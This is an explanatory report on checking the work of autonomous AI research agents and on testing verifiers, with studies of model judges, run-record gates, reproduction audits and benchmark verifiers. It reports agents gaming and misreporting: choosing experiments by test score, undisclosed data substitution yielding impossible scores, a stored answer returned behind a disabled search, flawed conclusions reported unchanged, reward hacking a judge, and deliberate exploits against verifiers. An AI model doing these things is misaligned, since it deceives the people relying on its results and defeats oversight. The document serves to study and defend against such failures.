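The first six faults leave a contradiction in the package, and nearly every judge found them. The last two are omissions. Claude Fable 5 flagged seven of the eight faulty packages, so it must have caught at least one omission, and it raised no false alarms.

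The judges' instructions, as well as the missing plan, may explain why they did so badly on omissions. The judges were told to look for both kinds of omission, but also to abstain when unsure and not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of a defect. A judge following those last two instructions would leave most omissions unreported.

No judge in the test called a faulty package clean. Of the 144 verdicts on faulty packages, 104 reported a defect, 32 were abstentions and 8 were technical failures such as timeouts. But a pipeline that treats "no objection" as approval would have let through 33 of the 36 packages with omissions. Treating every abstention as a warning wouldn't work well either, because the judges abstained on 63 of the 144 sound packages, about twice as often as on the faulty ones.

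A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight faults and blocked none of the sound packages. Waks and Glocker point out that this comparison favors the program, which had more information than the judges and a rule written for the particular fault in each package. They also wrote the packages and the faults themselves. They have not yet run the fairer test, in which the judges get the plans too.

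### What code and logs add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did vary the information while keeping the judge the same. They collected projects from two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, and looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks that are easy or unrepresentative
- letting test data leak into training
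- misusing or selectively reporting metrics
- picking which experiment to report by its test results

Each fault had a set of 200 projects, half of which contained it. The auditor, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, judged every project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, code and logs.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with code and logs | False alarms, with code and logs |
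|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4 to 74.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its verdict barely helped to tell them apart.

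The better audit still raised many false alarms. Suppose one project in ten has a given fault. Among 1,000 projects, the auditor with code and logs would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22 percent of its flags would be correct. A clean verdict would be more useful, because it would raise the chance that a project is free of the fault from 90 to about 97 percent.

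These figures also depend on the logs being accurate. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they edited the code and then changed the logs to match. A worker that writes its own logs could omit the leak, and then the extra files would help much less.

A log of all the experiments can show that a system selected its result by test score, which a reader can't detect from a paper that describes only the chosen experiment. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and use a model to choose which one to develop or report. To test how they choose, researchers took sets of five finished experiments in which the best one in training was also the best on the test data. They then swapped the test scores so that the best in training had the worst test score, and let each system choose again. Before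 the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 82 percent of the time and never picked the one with the worst. After the swap, it picked the best 31.5 percent of the time and the worst 49 percent. Agent Laboratory shifted the same way but less. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result for the same reason that rerunning a method and keeping the best score does.

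The researchers also found workers changing the data. They randomly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in a test set, so that a legitimate method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97 percent or more. It had used a subset of the supplied data or generated its own, rather than peeking at the test labels, and the papers did not always disclose this. Anyone who knew about the flipped labels would have seen that the score was impossible, but the papers' ordinary readers would not have known about them.

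### A gate that asks for the run record

A model that reads logs costs money and makes mistakes. A cheaper approach is to accept a claim only if a program can look up a record of the work. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that does this in six steps.

1. Before the experiment, the agents write a contract. It names the run's identifier, the metrics with their permitted ranges, the required files, and the required status, "FINISHED". In Chen's example, a training task must log a validation loss between 0 and 5 and at least one complete pass through the data, and must leave a model file, a metrics file and a log.
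2. An approval gate rejects contracts with missing fields, metrics without types, empty file lists or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve.
3. The experiment runs and records its results in MLflow, a common program for tracking experiments.
4. A second gate asks MLflow for the run. The claim fails if no run has that identifier or if the run didn't finish.
5. The gate lists the run's files and fails the claim if a required one is missing.
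6. If the contract sets required metrics, the gate checks that the run logged each one and that its value is in range.

Chen tested three versions on eight small machine-learning tasks. With no gates, the worker claimed success on all eight without evidence for any of them, which Chen counts as a false-claim rate of 100 percent. Chen reports a rate of 25 percent with only the second gate and zero with both. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth.

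The drop from 25 percent to zero doesn't show that adding the approval gate stopped any false claims. Two tasks account for the 25 percent. In one, the contract specified eight metrics and the run logged five. In the other, the contract had a placeholder where the run's identifier should have been. According to Chen, the second gate rejected both claims, so neither would have reached a report as a success. Adding the approval gate was still useful because it caught the problems before the system spent time on the runs.

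With both gates, the system passed the first of those tasks by cutting its contract from eight metrics to five. The three dropped metrics may not have mattered, but if a pipeline can shrink the contract until the work passes, a pass shows only that the work met the final contract. Readers need to see the original contract too.

Chen ran each task once per version and argues that this is enough because a record either exists or doesn't. That is true of a given run, but a worker might leave a record in one run and not in the next, and eight tasks is a small sample.

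The larger problem is that false claims can pass the gate's checks. The file check compares names, so an empty file called model.pt would pass. Chen writes that nobody can fake a run identifier without logging something to MLflow, but a worker can log a run that trains nothing, record an accuracy of 84.1 percent, and mark the run finished. One of Chen's examples of a false claim is a report of 94.3 percent accuracy when the metrics file has 76.2. The published procedure would pass this claim if the contract allowed anything from 0 to 100, because it compares the logged value with the contract's range and never with the report.

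EviBound therefore checks that records exist, rather than that certain words appear in the write-up. This is an improvement, because producing a finished run takes more work than writing "95% CI", and the gate stops claims that have no record behind them. But it doesn't establish whether the record supports the claim.

### Five rungs for one report

The ladder from Ding and colleagues near the start ranks kinds of check. We can also rank how much someone has established about a single report, as the ladder below does for the report that claimed a gain of 2.8 points over five seeds.

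| Rung | What the checker does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The file exists | Looks for results.csv | The file is empty, damaged or invented |
| 2. Its numbers match the text | Recomputes both averages, the gain and the interval from the file | The worker typed the numbers in |
| 3. A rerun gives the same numbers | Runs the code again with the same seeds | The code does something other than the report describes, or the report leaves runs out |
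| 4. The run matches the approved plan | Compares the data, methods, seeds, metrics and list of runs with the plan | The plan was poor |
| 5. The design answers the question | Asks whether the comparison could show what the report claims | The judge may be mistaken |

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited research projects produced by an agent system. One project needed a trained model stored in PFCNet.pth. That file existed, but it contained a web page instead of the model, so the full pipeline couldn't run. Running only the scoring stage gave an image-quality score of 30.66, but the score in the project's report was 32.24.

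A short program can check whether the numbers in the text match the evidence. If results.csv holds ten accuracies, labeled by method and seed, the program can recompute the reported gain of 2.8 points and the interval from 1.0 to 4.6. This catches a report that swaps the two methods, provided the file labels them correctly. It does not catch a worker that invented all ten accuracies and calculated everything else correctly.

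Rerunning code exposes numbers that no code produced, but it won't catch code that produces the right number in the wrong way. In one task from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent had to search for a setting that reduces errors in a quantum computer. The agent wrote a real search but put it behind a switch that was off by default. With the switch off, the script returned a stored answer, so anyone who reran it as delivered would get the same answer without any search taking place. Comments in the code disclosed this, but a checker had to read them or trace which part of the script ran.

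In a less blatant case from Shen and colleagues, a report credited a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to one statistical technique, but the evaluation code used a different one. The code ran without trouble, so only someone who compared it with the report's description would notice the mismatch.

A failed rerun can also mislead. For another project, OpenAI's coding agent Codex simplified the experiment to save computing time and concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement. Shen and colleagues' auditor ran the official version and got exactly the reported score.

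**The run matches the approved plan.** Suppose the plan for the five-seeds task had called for eight seeds. The worker ran all eight, got gains of −0.9, 0.3 and −1.0 on the other three, and reported only the five good ones. Every reported number is genuine, and rerunning those five seeds reproduces it. With all eight, the average gain falls from 2.8 to 1.55 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 3.3, so the data no longer rule out zero effect.

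Waks and Glocker's remedy is to list every expected run before the work starts. If the plan calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, the worker must account for the other four, and a retry doesn't add a new run to the list. The plan also specifies how to treat missing results.

A plan must also say which changes the worker may make. Moving files to another folder is harmless, but changing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once) may be only a convenience or may change the result. Waks and Glocker suggest fixing the rules for adapting the study rather than every step. A worker could then stop a hopeless run early under a rule written beforehand, but would need new approval to switch the main metric.

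All of this fails if the worker can edit the plan. Waks and Glocker require a person to approve the plan through a channel the agent can't use, and they assume that a system outside the worker's control records what ran. An audit of their prototype attempted unauthorized steps across 14 cases. The prototype refused the steps in 11 cases, and the audit never reached the other three, so some possible ways around its controls remain untested.

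A verifier should check that a study's design can answer its question, because a study can follow its plan exactly and still show nothing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that tested whether a small, easily interpreted model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. The agent used real data and split them properly by time, and the small model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60 percent is typical. The comparison therefore gave almost no evidence that the small model forecasts well.

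In its review of its own paper, the agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still left the 22.4 percent figure at the start of the abstract. Retraining the network, or adding a simple forecast that repeats the last value, would have taken about one line of code.

Answering this last question takes some idea of how well a working baseline should do, so comparing files isn't enough. The question can be asked earlier, though. A design flaw is often visible in the plan or the manuscript, and finding it there avoids a rerun.

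### How often the files disagree with the text

Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects released by AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to find record-setting AI models. They could not verify 92 because 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, 10 lacked code and 3 lacked a report. They audited the other 96 by hand, with models suggesting possible problems and three of the researchers confirming them.

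| Result of the audit | Projects (of 96) |
|---|---|
| At least one mismatch between the report and the code | 28 |
| A rerun reproduced the reported numbers | 33 |
| The numbers reproduced but the code didn't match the report | 8 |
| The numbers reproduced and the code matched | 25 |

The most common mismatch was code whose central steps differed substantially from the description, which occurred in 10 projects. Seven projects leaked test data or labels. Only one had results typed directly into the code, so a search for invented numbers would have missed most of the problems in this sample.

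About a quarter of the reproducible projects still had results that didn't match the text. This is the best evidence here for treating the rerun and the comparison with the text as separate checks. Only 25 of the original 188 projects passed both. Many of the others failed only because something was missing, so not all of them are wrong, but a reader has only the worker's word for their results.

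*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found much higher rates. It tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn mostly from published science, for a total of 800 runs.

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| The method doesn't support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code doesn't implement the method described | 72.1% |
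| No run supports a claim in the report | 60.5% |
| An experiment doesn't test the hypothesis it is said to test | 52.5% |

The gap between 72 percent here and 29 percent in the AutoSOTA projects probably has several causes. Seventy of the 100 tasks were open-ended, with no score to aim for, which makes it easier for an agent to describe work it didn't do. Shen and colleagues also had people confirm each mismatch, whereas a model judge produced the rates in this table. The judge agreed fairly well with experts overall, but the researchers don't report its accuracy on each kind of failure, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

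The first row shows that in most runs the worker had already written down the objection a good reviewer would raise. A pipeline could easily be changed to hold back the report until the worker repaired the flaw or withdrew the conclusion. This wouldn't catch flaws the worker never noticed, and a worker trained against such a rule might learn to review its own work more mildly.

### Judges that run the code

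Reading 800 full records by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers built a judge that could open every file and run code. It had to cite a log line, file name or exact value for each problem it reported. They measured its agreement with three experts on 50 runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in a single pass and 0.85 for the experts with one another. The judge found 81 percent of the failures the experts had marked, and the transcript-only model found 64 percent.

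Access to the files explains only part of the better judge's advantage. That judge also had a detailed rubric, nine rules against common mistakes, and a program that made it redo weak analyses. The transcript-only model had none of these, and the experiment didn't test them separately. The researchers had used the same 50 runs to refine their categories, so agreement on new runs could be lower.

Shen and colleagues' auditor, ReAgent, first lists a report's claims and looks for the code behind each one, without running anything. A second agent then runs the experiments. It may fix a file path or install missing software, but it may not change the method, because then it would no longer be testing the original report. The result for each claim is matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. The damaged PFCNet file counted as blocked, a category that separates missing or unusable materials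 from false claims.

ReAgent found 23 of the 28 projects that had a mismatch according to the hand audit, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 without one. Its verdict on whether the results reproduced was right for 90.6 percent of projects, though always answering "no" would have been right for 66 percent. ReAgent got both verdicts right for 70.8 percent of projects, compared with 35.4 percent for Codex running the same model, GPT-5.4.

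The third auditor in the comparison used an approach that Luo and colleagues had designed to find hidden research faults. It caught every mismatch, but it flagged 94 of the 96 projects, so it was no help in deciding which to accept. It may have done poorly because the approach was designed for other faults. The result also shows that an auditor with access to the code can still be useless if nobody has tuned it to the question.

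### What a checker can get hold of

A checker can examine the evidence only as far as the available files allow. Ding and colleagues reviewed the papers and public materials of 24 working research systems and recorded what each released.

| Released or disclosed | Systems (of 24) | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | Comparing the method with the text, and rerunning it |
| Prompts | 17 | Rerunning any step that a model performed |
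| How the system selected its reported results | 16 | Finding out whether it left runs out |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | Reproducing a particular run |

Although 83 percent release code, only 38 percent release the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a particular run. Someone with the code but no seeds can retrain the models and check whether the new gain falls in a similar range, but can't tell whether the reported 84.1 percent came from a lucky seed or was made up.

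The situation could be worse, because Ding and colleagues didn't try to run the released code. Among Shen and colleagues' projects, missing data and trained models were a much more common obstacle than missing code. The count for selection is also less certain than the others. When a second person reclassified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two classifications matched 90 percent of the time on what a system had released but only 60 percent on whether it disclosed selection. The survey didn't record whether anyone had approved a plan before the work began, so it has no figure for the fourth rung.

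Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the full logs and code with any paper by an AI system, and their results support this. A pipeline developer can set the same requirement more easily, because they control what the worker must hand in and can have the pipeline record each run itself.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematics seems to be the exception. A formal proof is its own evidence, and rerunning it through Lean takes little effort and gives the same answer each time, so it passes the first three rungs almost automatically.

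The fourth remains, because Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. The mismatch can be harder to spot than in a statement about numbers that are both above 5 and below 3.

A small omission can change the problem. The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, can be stated formally as "for every whole number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime." Without "greater than n", the statement requires only one such pair, so 3 and 5 prove it for every n. Lean would correctly accept this proof, because the weaker statement is true, but the proof doesn't show that there are infinitely many pairs.

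The error can also be in a definition. If the worker's file defines "prime" to include every odd number, even the full statement becomes easy to prove. The final line would look right to anyone who didn't check the definition.

As Waks and Glocker argue, the same formal file can be a correct answer to one problem and a wrong answer to another, and you can't tell from the file which problem was intended. The risk grows when models write the statements as well as the proofs. Ding and colleagues describe systems that translate problems into formal language in bulk to make training data, and others that invent their own conjectures and prove them.

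Someone who knows the problem therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. These often take up a few lines, even when the proof takes up thousands, so the proof checker still saves most of the work.

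## Testing a verifier before relying on it

A proof checker is unusual because people know in advance what it leaves unchecked. With most verifiers, and especially model judges, a developer can't tell how often they err by reading the code or the prompt. The developer has to measure that by running the verifier on work of known quality and counting its mistakes.

### One fault at a time

The basic test is to plant faults in copies of work known to be good, with one fault per copy. If a copy has three faults, the verifier may reject it for the one that is easiest to detect, and the tester doesn't learn whether it would have caught the other two. The test also needs correct work in an unusual form, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

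Zhang and colleagues, who built the verifier-writing system Veritas, turned this into a routine for checking benchmark verifiers. A verifier had to accept the reference solution and reject an attempt that did nothing. It also had to reject near-misses, which skip one step or get one value slightly wrong, and accept equivalents, such as the reference solution with a harmless extra lookup. The researchers then deleted checks from the verifier one at a time. If no verdict changed, the test cases weren't testing the deleted check. When a case got an unexpected verdict, a person decided whether the verifier or the case was wrong.

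A tester can run the same test on the string critic in the five-seeds task, which searches for "baseline", "five seeds", "95% CI" and two percentages. The tester copies honest reports, all worded like the one in the original example, and makes one change to each copy.

| Change to the honest report | Right verdict | Reports | Critic passes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the interval | Fail | 40 | 0 | 0% |
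| Delete the baseline's result | Fail | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Delete the number of seeds | Fail | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Attach each accuracy to the wrong method | Fail | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Use validation figures instead of test figures | Fail | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Delete the runs and keep the report | Fail | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| None | Pass | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| Write "seeds 0 to 4" instead of "five seeds" | Pass | 25 | 0 | 100% |

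The critic catches 90 of the 100 faulty reports, but it never catches three of the six kinds of fault. Its overall catch rate is high only because the tester planted few of those three. With equal numbers of each fault, the critic would catch 50 percent of the faulty reports. The overall false-rejection rate, also 50 percent, depends just as much on how many reworded reports the tester included.

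The wording of a planted fault also affects whether the critic catches it. The critic flags a report when the tester deletes the confidence interval, but passes one that says "We did not compute a 95% CI."

One example of each wording is enough to test a fixed rule, but a model judge needs more. If a judge catches all n examples of a fault, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For three examples the limit is 63 percent, so a judge that catches all three could still miss most faults of that type. The limit falls to 14 percent for 20 examples and 3 percent for 100.

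A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same case from one run to the next. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted faults in research claims and gave each judge the claims with their evidence. Over five runs, one judge gave the same verdict every time on 396 of 504 cases. A judge that could use a calculator was consistent on only 259.

The judges in that study sometimes rejected a faulty claim because of a different defect and missed the planted one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found a similar problem in five older models. When they correctly called a program buggy, their explanations named the right type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test set. A judge that rejects work for the wrong reason leads the worker to fix the wrong thing, and may pass the next version with the real fault still there. It is safer to count a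 fault as caught only if the judge identifies it.

### What the test finds in published verifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the official verifier of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, on 146 airline and banking tasks. For 89 tasks, it judged every case correctly. For another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53 percent of a task's near-misses. The other 24 tasks require the agent to leave the database unchanged. For 23 of these, the verifier checked only that, so an agent that did nothing got full marks. A single error rate for the whole benchmark would have hidden these differences between tasks.

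They also tested DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose verifiers they considered the strongest of those they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.

Near-misses are most useful close to the line between right and wrong. The model judge for another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, has instructions to tolerate numerical errors of up to 5 percent. It wrongly failed values that were 4 percent off on 100 of 500 tasks, and wrongly passed values that were 6 percent off on 40. A tester who tried only values that were far too high might have concluded that the judge applied its tolerance correctly.

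Many developers test a verifier only by running the reference solution through it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers for its own set of tasks, in which agents revive old software. Of these defects, 24 rejected correct work and two passed incorrect work. Running the reference solution can miss such defects when the solution and the verifier share the same assumptions. For example, the reference solution may meet a numerical threshold that nobody could meet by following the written specification.

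False rejections can also be concentrated in a few tasks. A verifier that rejects every case for its task adds only a little to the average false-rejection rate, but it makes that task impossible to pass. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests model-written verifiers and has 1,566 correct test cases, counts the false rejections from such verifiers separately.

An impossible task is easy to mistake for a hard one. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected difficult tasks from dozens of agent benchmarks and had people review the hardest ones. The reviewers rejected about a third as broken. One verifier required specific labels and log messages that were not in the instructions.

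### Altered reference actions in Gaia2

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, tests agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps. Its verifier takes all the actions that changed something and compares them with a short list of reference actions. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, uses a model judge for free text, and checks the order and timing of the actions.

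In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested this verifier by altering the reference actions. Some alterations kept the solution correct and others made it wrong, so the researchers knew what each verdict should be. For example, a reply reworded without changing its meaning should pass, but the same reply to a different email should fail. These tests are quick to repeat after every change to the verifier. However, the researchers caution that the tests catch only behavior somebody anticipated, and that altered reference actions may not resemble what agents do.

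Gaia2 tested its verifier on 450 real agent runs labeled by hand. The verifier agreed with 98 percent of the labels, and 99 percent of the runs it passed had succeeded. It passed 95 percent of the successful runs. The comparison was a plain judge, in which the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. That judge agreed with 72 percent of the labels, and only 53 percent of the runs it passed had succeeded. These figures imply that the plain judge passed roughly a third of the failed runs, while Gaia2's verifier passed under 1 percent.

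Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the verifier raised the false-rejection rate from 5 percent to 11 percent, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the prompts with Llama. Developers who upgrade the model in a verifier need to test the verifier again.

Another failure appeared only when the researchers used an early version of the verifier as the reward in training. In search tasks, the only action that counts is the agent's final message. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly convoluted text that contained no answer, and the model judge passed it. Altering the reference actions would not have produced such a message, because every alteration started from a sensible solution. A general check on message style prevented such messages in later training runs.

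Before training, a developer can estimate which known flaw a model will exploit from how often the model triggers each one and how often the judge accepts it. This doesn't help with flaws nobody has listed. If the verifier will supply rewards, it also helps to run a short training trial and have people read the highest-scoring outputs.

### Comparing a verifier with people

Rosset and colleagues' judge for agents that operate websites had a false-pass rate of 1 percent on 140 runs that in-house experts labeled and 8 percent on 106 runs that outside annotators labeled. It also rejected 32 percent of the successful runs in the first set and 31 percent in the second.

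The researchers also ran two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own judge used. The table shows the results on the 140 in-house runs, with agreement measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Model | False passes | False rejections | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
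| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Rosset and colleagues' judge | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

Upgrading both older judges to the newer model made them much stricter, and WebJudge's agreement with people fell. A developer who tracked only false passes would have counted both upgrades as clear improvements.

The 1 percent is probably optimistic, because the developer used those 140 runs to improve the judge over 32 experiments. The 8 percent from outside annotators is a better estimate for new work.

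Rosset and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this holds only for labels the annotators gave after seeing the judge's verdict and reasoning. With those labels, the judge's kappa on the outside runs was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between the two annotators. With the labels they gave beforehand, the judge's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators at that stage.

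The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, about one in six, and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. They may have deferred to the judge, or the judge may have pointed out real faults. Some evidence supports the second explanation. One annotator admitted crediting details that were probably true but didn't appear in any screenshot. Model judges often make this mistake too.

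The researchers found what to fix by reading individual errors. Some rubrics tested a related quantity instead of the one the task asked about. If the task asked how many people work remotely, for example, a criterion might ask for the number of remote job postings, so an agent could pass by answering a different question. The researchers fixed this by adding an instruction that every criterion must test exactly what the task asks about. In the five-seeds task, a criterion that asks only for "accuracy" has the same flaw, because a validation figure would satisfy it.

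Other rubrics included requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a concert and some songs by its performers, but the rubric also required ticket prices and links. A good run failed with 5 of 9 points, but passed with 5 of 6 without the extra criteria.

A coding agent found the fix for related quantities. It started from the expert's best version and was told to improve agreement with people without raising the false-pass rate. It made two other changes in the same round, so the effect of the fix alone is unknown. Chance also makes small improvements hard to detect. With identical prompts, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs, and one improvement that looked large was partly due to chance.

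### Searching for undeserved passes

A model can also look for ways to pass that no person has thought of. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. A model judge decided which passes were undeserved, and people who checked its findings for 49 of the tasks found no mistakes. The share of exploitable tasks may be higher, since failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

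To repair such verifiers, the researchers first moved each one into a separate workspace that the worker couldn't change and copied in only the files it needed to judge. They then ran a loop.

1. An attacking model reads the verifier's code and tries to get a pass without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a second model studies the attempt and proposes a repair.
3. A reviewer rejects the repair if it weakens a real check or changes what the task requires.
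4. The repaired verifier must accept every saved honest solution.
5. A fresh worker, which hasn't seen the verifier or any solution, must be able to do the task honestly and pass.
6. If the repair survives all of this, the attacker starts again on the new version.

Steps 3 to 5 prevent the loop from rejecting every solution as a way to block attacks. In one case, all 11 saved solutions passed a repaired verifier, but the fresh worker's correct solution failed because it needed a file that the repaired verifier no longer copied. The repairing model added the file back and kept its other checks.

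The loop used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The last two columns give the share of deliberate attempts that earned an undeserved pass.

| Verifiers | Honest attempts that passed | Undeserved passes, code hidden | Undeserved passes, code visible |
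|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of the loop | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After 15 rounds without steps 3 to 5 | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

With the code hidden, the separate workspace accounted for most of the improvement. The full loop then more than halved the remaining undeserved passes with little harm to honest solutions, and cost about $1.45 per task in model fees. Without steps 3 to 5, the verifiers resisted attacks slightly better but rejected many more honest solutions.

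The repaired verifiers are still far from secure. When Opus 5 could read the code, 63.1 percent of its attempts succeeded, and it got at least one undeserved pass in three tries on 71.6 percent of the tasks. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary workers would get undeserved passes less often. The weaker model could solve all 102 tasks, and the researchers had honest solutions to replay for each one, so the loop may do worse on harder tasks.

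### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests. Some planted changes also turn out not to be faults. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement. On at least 18 DeepSWE tasks, deleting a single line removed only a comment or documentation. Counting these harmless changes as false passes would make the verifiers look much worse than they are.

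One remedy is to take the types of fault from real failures. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tests a judge of models' reasoning about software vulnerabilities, and checks that its types of error occur in real reasoning before planting them. Waks and Glocker made no such check for the eight study-package faults they devised.

Another test is to measure the verifier on both planted faults and faults that agents make on their own. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, did this with a verifier called SAURON, in which a model gathers evidence and a separate checker confirms each claim at its source before it can count. On 637 pairs of agent runs, each with one clean run and one containing a planted fault, SAURON caught 97 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean runs. On 100 runs with no planted faults, which people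 had graded on 2,586 criteria, it caught 97 percent of the unmet criteria, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the met ones. The planted faults seem to have been a fair guide to how SAURON handles unplanted ones, though both sets of runs came from the same collection of personal-assistant tasks.

### The price of strictness

A developer can always catch more faults by rejecting more work. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) measured this tradeoff on mathematical descriptions of planning problems, 132 with a planted fault and 60 without. The last column shows the likelihood ratio of a pass, calculated from the study's figures.

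| Verifier | Faulty work flagged | Good work flagged | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of tests | 47.7% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Qwen judge | 87.1% | 53.3% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge, five votes | 93.2% | 11.7% | 13.0 |

A pass from the Qwen judge is stronger evidence than a pass from the fixed tests, but the judge rejects more than half of the good work, so its objections would be little use to a worker. The DeepSeek judge is better on both counts, so strictness isn't the only way to catch more faults. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed tests, because one kind of planted fault couldn't change any decision and they were right to ignore it. But the good work in the sample had already passed those tests, so their rejecting none of it isn't new evidence.

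### When the test becomes a target

A published test can itself be gamed. A worker that knows which faults the tester plants can avoid only those, and a developer can tune a verifier to catch them without making it better at anything else. When Zhang and colleagues improved Veritas, they guarded against this by automatically rejecting any edit that named a task or benchmark and by requiring improvement on tasks separate from those that had suggested the edit. They kept an edit in only four of 32 rounds.

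Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that publishing old, repaired flaws is much less risky than showing a worker the checks it is about to face. Against the repaired verifiers, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1 percent of attempts without a list of publicly known weaknesses, 5.2 percent with the list, and 63.1 percent when it could see the current code.

A developer can reserve some planted faults and unusual correct solutions for testing the verifier, without tuning on them or showing them to the worker, and replace them once they have influenced a change. The requirements should stay public. A verifier that enforces a requirement the worker has never seen will reject correct work, as the verifier that required unmentioned labels and log messages did.
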